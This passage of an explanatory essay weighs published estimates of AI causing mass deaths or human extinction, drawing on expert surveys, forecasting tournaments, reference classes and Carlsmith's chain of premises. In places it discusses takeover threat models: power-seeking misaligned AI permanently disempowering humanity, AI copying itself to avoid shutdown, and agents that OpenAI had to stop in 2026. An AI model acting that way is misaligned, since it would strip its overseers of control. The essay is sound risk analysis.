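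- **Response:** The skeptics had more faith that society would deal with the danger in time.

Some skeptics also pointed out that AI might do most mental tasks but still need people for many less common ones, or might lack the physical abilities to do much harm.

These points rested on different starting assumptions. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both groups could cite real history. The skeptics also distrusted arguments with many steps as a way of predicting the future, while the worried group gave them more weight.

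The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the worried group said 40% and the skeptics 30%. This question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period, so the answers don't prove that the groups disagree only about timing. But the skeptics, who put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, evidently didn't dismiss the danger in later centuries, and many of them called even their own low figures worryingly high.

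The participants then looked for "cruxes," questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. A clear yes would worry the skeptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while a clear no would reassure the other side because AI would have improved for years without this danger appearing. Still, the institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points. AI's effect on the economy, though prominent in public debate, was a weak crux.

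The break-ins of 2026 are roughly the type of evidence the skeptics had asked for, but they fall short because OpenAI was able to stop its agents. A single event is unlikely to settle the argument for either side.

### Asking the machines

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the 0% to 70% among human researchers. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control 88% of the time and malicious use almost never.

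This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 well-informed witnesses would be, because language models learn from human writing, including the published surveys and years of articles about them. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Developers also train their models on overlapping material and in similar ways, so the models share many errors.

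A standard formula shows how much this matters. If any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), averaging 241 answers removes no more error than averaging two independent ones:

241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2

And if the models are mostly repeating what people have written, even those two add nothing new.

The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models' estimates partly reflect what they can actually do, but says the data don't show this. More capable models may instead have learned more from the writing of people who worry about AI. One way to find out would be to train a model without any published estimates and ask it the same question.

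### Looking for a million deaths

None of the studies so far gives a probability for a million deaths or more. The panel's thresholds go from 50 deaths straight to 800 million, the Delphi study combines deaths with financial losses, and the others cover either the death of a tenth of humanity or extinction and equivalent outcomes. Among the panel studies, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biology comes closest, with a threshold of 100,000 deaths, but it covers only one kind of disaster and includes epidemics unrelated to AI.

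One small study addresses the question directly. In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters known for doing well in tournaments, published estimates for a long list of disasters. They estimated the probability that each would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Their combined estimate for AI was 10%, compared with 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic and 2.2% for biological weapons.

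The 10% figure combines six people's answers, which were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. The median is 13% and the ordinary average is 17%. With so few answers so far apart, the estimate depends nearly as much on the method as on the answers.

One forecaster's notes show where a high number can come from. They give a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

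0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

Those figures include wars fought with AI as well as takeovers and misuse. Samotsvety let a single event count under several headings, so a world war in which someone used an AI-invented biological weapon would count as war, biological weapons and AI. The forecasters weren't sure whether a war that AI merely provoked should count as an AI disaster. If such wars make up much of the 10%, it overlaps heavily with the 23% for war.

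There are other reasons to treat the figure carefully. The seven contributors included Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and they described their work as a mixture of models and judgment calls. The forecasts are also two years old. Still, this is the only published estimate that isolates the outcome many people have in mind when they ask whether AI could kill millions.

The panel's results allow a rough cross-check. A higher death toll can't be more probable than a lower one, so the median expert's probability of at least a million deaths by 2050 should be between 1% and 62% with slow progress, and between 5% and 62% with rapid progress. If we assume that the probability falls by the same proportion each time the death toll rises tenfold, it comes to about 5% with slow progress and 14% with rapid progress.

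Nobody on the panel gave those two numbers, which depend on an assumption of steady decline chosen for convenience. The 62% also includes events that do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone. If such events accounted for half of the 62%, the two numbers would drop to about 4% and 10%. The assumption would also be wrong for anyone who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expects that an AI able to kill a million people would kill everyone.

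### The estimates side by side

The table lists the questions in order of death toll, from smallest to largest. The last column matters as much as the percentages, because several of these outcomes could happen without anyone dying.

| Outcome | Period | Who answered | Estimate | Must people die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from AI | By 2050 | 2026 panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | No |
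| More than 100,000 deaths in an epidemic that people cause, with or without AI | In 2028 | 46 experts on biology and biological security | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | Yes |
| More than 1 million deaths, or $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2025 to 2030 | 272 experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% | No |
| More than 1 million direct deaths from AI in one year | October 2024 to 2034 | Six forecasters (Samotsvety) | 10%, with answers from 1% to 40% | Yes |
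| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if progress is slow | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 2026 panel, experts | 0.08%, 1% and 2% | Yes |
| The same, if progress is rapid | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 2026 panel, experts | 1%, 5% and 10% | Yes |
| The same, with no assumption about progress | By 2100 | 2022 tournament | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% | Yes |
| Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | No |
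| The same | No deadline | 241 language models (Kauk) | Median 10% | No |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse because of AI | By 2100 | 22 participants, 2023 | Worried group 20%, skeptics 0.12% | Almost certainly |
| Extinction because of AI | By 2100 | 2022 tournament | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Yes, everyone |

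## How much the probability estimates are worth

We can't check Hubinger's estimate against a track record, because it covers a single decade, ending in September 2036, and if what he fears happens, nobody will be alive to check it. With a weather forecaster, we can take all the days she gave a 10% chance of rain and count how many were wet.

His 10% is a degree of belief, not a frequency. One way to define such a belief is to imagine two lottery tickets with the same prize. One pays out if the event happens, and the other pays out if you draw the only red ball from a bag of ten balls. A person who doesn't care which ticket she gets is giving the event a 10% chance. For extinction, the comparison has to ignore the fact that no one would be alive to spend the prize. The number therefore has a definite meaning as a report of someone's opinion, but how much others can learn from it depends on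 how the person arrived at it.

### A hunch with a percent sign

Several critics argued in autumn 2026 that people arrive at these numbers by guessing. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many such numbers only produces another baseless one. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate," as Harford reports in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

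Harford, an economist, doubts that even a correct probability estimate would be much use. He tells the story of a large computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was 10% still wouldn't know whether to spend its money on disease surveillance, missile warning systems or alignment research.

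Gold is more concerned about how the public interprets the number. Most people assume that a percentage from a head of alignment is an expert's calculation. But Hubinger finished college in 2019, and Gold says people who make such claims often have little experience of biology, infrastructure or government. He wants employees of AI companies to explain what could go wrong without giving a percentage.

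The computer engineer Bryan Cantrill also thinks that fear of extinction spreads from person to person, until the number of frightened experts starts to look like evidence. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) compares this to a prank he played as a student. He and some friends walked into a room full of people writing term papers and announced that a virus was spreading through their machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work, and some refused to believe him when he said it was a prank.

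Cantrill also quotes Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The rule can't settle an argument between people who start with different probabilities, because they need different amounts of evidence to reach the same conclusion. If you start by giving AI a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, you should accept 10% only after seeing evidence that is about 110,000 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If you start at 1%, evidence 11 times as likely is enough.

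### Why not just say "unlikely"?

Scott Alexander answered an earlier round of these complaints in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that percentages distinguish degrees of likelihood better than adverbs do. Nobody objects when an engineer says that people probably won't reach Mars by 2050, but she might also want to distinguish a trip to Pluto, which is very unlikely by then, from a trip to another galaxy, which is close to impossible.

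A Cold War episode supports him. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility." They had all agreed on that wording, but when one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

People who refuse to estimate a probability still have to judge the risk. A government that spends nothing on a danger, for example, has decided that the risk is small or that nobody can reduce it.

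Alexander also argues that giving a probability doesn't imply any particular level of knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a bent coin if you have no idea which way it is bent. He's right, but the critics therefore have a point too, because a listener can't tell from the number alone whether it is based on years of data or a moment's thought.

He goes too far when he adds that someone with no knowledge should say 50%. That follows if there are only two possibilities, that AI destroys the world or that it doesn't. But if the possibilities are divided into the five ranges in the ladder of outcomes, from fewer than 50 deaths up to extinction, the same reasoning gives each range 20%.

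His best example is the forecasting group Samotsvety. When its members say that something has a 17% chance, it happens about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used their numbers would make more money than one who guessed. People know this because they have been able to check many of the group's forecasts against what happened. They can't yet do that for its forecasts of extinction. The example therefore shows that numbers can be a good way to express a belief about a one-off event, but not that anyone's belief about extinction is accurate.

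Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, accepts Alexander's view of probability but thinks it is a poor guide to speaking in public. Among people who talk this way all the time, a 20% chance that AI kills everyone means something like "unlikely but far from impossible." Everyone else mostly meets percentages in rain forecasts and surgery odds, which somebody has calculated. If your financial adviser put the chance of losing everything at 0.05% and later admitted that he had guessed, you would be angry, even if the guess had been his honest opinion. Valentine suggests saying first that no good model exists and that researchers disagree about the basic assumptions, although he expects journalists to cut that part. Hubinger wrote "I personally think" before his figure, but the Fox Business headline left that out and said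 that AI "has over 10% chance" of killing everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to companies, but they set a higher standard for forecasts used to justify laws. A ban on releasing open models, they argue, would take something valuable away from people, who would be entitled to an explanation. If a forecaster announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would change the law before asking for the forecaster's reasons.

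Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is well founded: point to similar cases in the past, derive it from a reliable model, or show that the forecaster has good judgment. They think all three fail for extinction by AI. A reader, Aryeh Englander, replied on AI Snake Oil that if the forecasts are that unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI would make things worse, either.

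### The forecasters' record

The best evidence on forecasters' judgment comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament also included questions with much earlier deadlines, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The organizers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

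Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
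| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they amount to one big surprise more than four separate ones.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, so their AI results don't show that they understand technology better or that we should prefer their 3%. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual total was about 10,000. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the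 two groups were about equally accurate.

Both did far better than educated members of the public. However, the typical forecaster didn't beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the existing trend will continue. The rules had an advantage, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show that the crowd could beat the trend rule. These forecasters therefore haven't shown that they can tell when a trend will break, which weakens the case for relying on them to say whether AI will break with the past.

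The correlation between accuracy on the early questions and views on long-term risk was close to zero, so the early results didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust, as the organizers had hoped they would. Accuracy on these questions is therefore no reason to dismiss the worried participants as bad forecasters or to believe the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

The two estimates may still not be equally good, because the 38 questions may have tested the wrong skill. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who is reliable on precise questions about next year can be unreliable on vague ones about the distant future. There is no evidence on whether the AI researchers' knowledge of AI or the superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting matters more here. Sarma and colleagues also cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions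 were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

The superforecasters should still raise their estimates, because AI progressed faster than they expected. Their estimates of the risk of extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, and four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, half of the experts' 3%. So part of the gap may come from the superforecasters expecting slow progress, although the experts underestimated progress too.

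### Why no track record could settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that scoring hardly penalizes forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. A common method penalizes a forecaster by the square of her error. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and she says 1%, the exaggeration adds about 0.0001 points to her average penalty. Saying 60% for an event with a 70% chance adds 0.01 points, a hundred times as much. She could therefore overstate every remote danger ten-thousandfold and still rank first if she forecast more ordinary events, such as elections, slightly better than her rivals.

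Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that if the two answered different sets of questions, telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million questions, even with a scoring method that is stricter about small probabilities. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would probably be enough, which is still more than anyone will answer in a lifetime.

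The stricter method also makes low estimates risky. A forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. A forecaster unsure whether a danger is closer to 0.01% or 1% therefore has a reason to lean toward the higher figure.

This is a good argument that a forecaster with a strong record could still say 1% when the real chance is one in a million. It applies less to smaller disasters. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the outcomes of a few such questions would be enough to identify a forecaster who was badly wrong.

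The tournament's next large batch of questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

### Counting similar cases

Good forecasters usually start with similar past cases. To predict how long a kitchen renovation will take, you could ask how long other people's took and then adjust for anything unusual about yours. Those other renovations are the reference class, and the rate at which an event happens within a reference class is the event's base rate.

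Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk well from the records of past drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that choosing a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by around 20%. Estimates of the risk from AI depend far more on which past cases are chosen for comparison.

One option is to count past disasters of the same size, whatever caused them. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* and found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Events ten times as deadly seem to be about ten times as rare, so he puts the chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.2% a year. That gives about a 5% chance over 25 years and 14% by 2100.

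For comparison, Harford reports forecasts made by AI systems for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters. The systems give an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and a less than 5% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by then.

The historical record is fuller for smaller disasters. Events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, equivalent to about eight million people today, happened at a rate of about 8% a year. If AI made them a tenth more frequent (an invented figure), it would add 0.8 percentage points a year, or about an 18% chance of at least one extra event by 2050. But famines and major wars have become much rarer since about 1960, so the current rate may be several times lower. The record also doesn't show how much AI will change the rate. Steinhardt notes that people have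 invented many technologies without any of them directly causing a catastrophe on this scale, so being new isn't enough to make AI dangerous. He worries about AI because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate, as past killers such as germs and armies could.

Another option is to count things that resemble superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several classes of such things, four of which give an estimate of the chance of extinction over about 50 years.

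| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Lowest to highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed threats to humanity | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar dangers | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Existing AI systems | Serious incidents, and how much worse one could be | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that people might have feared, none of which killed everyone | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
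| The arrival of a much more intelligent species | Species that died out after humans or other capable newcomers arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The average in the bottom row is more than 1,200 times the average in the top row. People will get a tiny number if they think of AI as one more item on a list of scary possibilities, such as an asteroid strike, and a large one if they think of it as a new species. But the original argument was about which of these comparisons fits AI better.

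Choices within a class matter as well. No invention has killed everyone, but Freitas-Groff can't conclude that the risk is zero, so he uses a standard formula that adds half an imaginary extinction to the record:

estimated risk = 0.5 ÷ (number of threatening inventions + 1)

The formula gives about 6% if the list has seven threatening inventions and 0.6% if it has 80. The result depends mostly on how many inventions the person making the list considers threatening.

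The species class needs similar care because it fits only an AI that can do without people. Steinhardt explains that predators rarely wipe out their prey, because when the prey becomes scarce the predators starve. Humans could hunt large mammals to extinction because they had other things to eat. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would be in the same position as an ordinary predator.

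Freitas-Groff gets a chance of extinction by 2070 anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combines the reference classes. He calls the exercise rough and offers the range as a starting point. Narayanan and Kapoor reject even that, because they think no past case is evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The classes are still useful for seeing what a forecast depends on. Most of them don't support odds of extinction above 50%, so someone who says 90% must rely almost entirely on arguments about how AI works. Someone who says one in ten million has to explain why none of the more worrying classes deserves any weight.

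Scientists can estimate the rate of asteroid impacts larger than any on record, because they have seen thousands of small ones and know how the frequency falls as the size rises. Researchers on Tetlock's project hope to learn something similar from AI disasters that cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people. This could work for accidents and attacks, where a large disaster may be a bigger version of a small one. But it would work badly for a takeover by a superintelligence, which might come after years with few accidents.

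### Multiplying six premises

Without a good reference class, a forecaster can break the event into steps and estimate each one. Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The figures in the lower and higher columns are invented, and each is within 20 percentage points of his.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
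|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI agents that plan well and understand the world, at an affordable cost | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Making aligned ones is much harder than making misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
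| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 25% | 60% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 99% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.8%** | **22%** |

Three people could disagree only moderately about each premise in this table and still reach answers that differ by a factor of 27. Someone who is pessimistic about one premise tends to be pessimistic about the next, so the differences tend to compound. If the disagreements were random, the high and low guesses would partly cancel out.

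In 2022 Carlsmith announced that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to his figures can produce a rise that large. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, doubles the result.

Long chains of premises lead to two opposite mistakes. One is to find a story more believable because it has more steps. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union. Another group estimated only the chance of a break in relations, and gave lower figures. But two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* can lead readers to make the same mistake.

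The other mistake is to treat connected steps as independent, which makes the answer too low. Harms criticized Bentham's Bulldog's calculation partly for this reason. Carlsmith's method avoids the problem if people imagine that the earlier premises have come true before they estimate the next one, but that is difficult to do.

Some forecasters replace each single figure with a range. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used the spread of people's answers for each step and calculated the risk for many combinations of those answers. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was below 1% in a third of the combinations and above 35% in about 8% of them. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, but a reader pointed out that an ordinary average of the same results is 9.65%.

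Bates had used the geometric mean of the odds, as Samotsvety did for its forecast of a million deaths. This method gives less weight to a few high answers than the ordinary average does. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the ordinary average is 25% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. The correct figure for someone deciding what to do is 25%, since that is how often the disaster would happen, but many forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining different people's opinions. Bates would rather readers look at the whole spread than at either average, but a news story has room for only one number, and in Bates's case that number could be six times as high depending on the choice of average.

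### Who answers, and what they have read

Survey responses can also be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often go into AI research because they believe the technology will change the world, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment in the AI safety community. Forecasters have a milder version of this problem because their community overlaps with effective altruism.

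They conclude that the estimates are probably too high. That may be true of safety researchers' estimates, but selection can also make estimates too low. People who think AI would probably kill everyone might refuse to build it, and people whose salaries depend on building it have a reason to believe it is safe. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among AI researchers as a whole.

The public's answers in the tournament depended heavily on the format, and wording affects other groups' answers too. Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing a question about when AGI will arrive can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Expert opinion is also unstable. The median date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier between two large surveys a year apart. If the experts had learned a lot from ChatGPT, the change brought their estimate closer to the truth, but one year's median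 may still be a poor predictor of the next year's.

Published estimates influence the answers to later surveys. If respondents all reported a number halfway between their own estimate and a published median of 5%, a researcher who privately believed 0.1% would report about 2.5%, and one who believed 30% would report 17.5%. Their answers would differ by a factor of about seven instead of 300, although neither had learned anything about AI.

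This could get worse if a future tournament also pays people for predicting one another's answers. Such payments encourage careful thought when participants have no better way to guess what others will say, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that participants can now look up the last tournament's medians.

Forecasts can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues describe how Moore's law, a prediction about computer chips, became a target that the whole industry planned around. A warning can make the harm it predicts less likely. If Hubinger's post helps to persuade governments to act and nobody dies, people will be tempted to say that he was wrong.

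### How strong each kind of evidence is

| Evidence | On at least a million deaths | On extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rates of war, epidemic and famine | Moderate. There are many cases, but AI's effect on the rate is a guess | Very weak. There are no cases |
| Comparisons with inventions or species | Weak, since they mostly measure something else | Weak. Different classes give answers more than 1,000 times apart |
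| Forecasters' track records | Moderate for the next few years, weak for 2050 | Very weak. Accuracy so far doesn't favor either side |
| Multiplied premises | Moderate where experiments can test a step, as in biology; otherwise weak | Weak as a number, but good for finding out where people disagree |
| Medians from surveys and panels | Weak to moderate | Weak. They show what the respondents believe |
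| One insider's percentage | Weak | Very weak as a number, though it is a reason to ask what the insider has seen |
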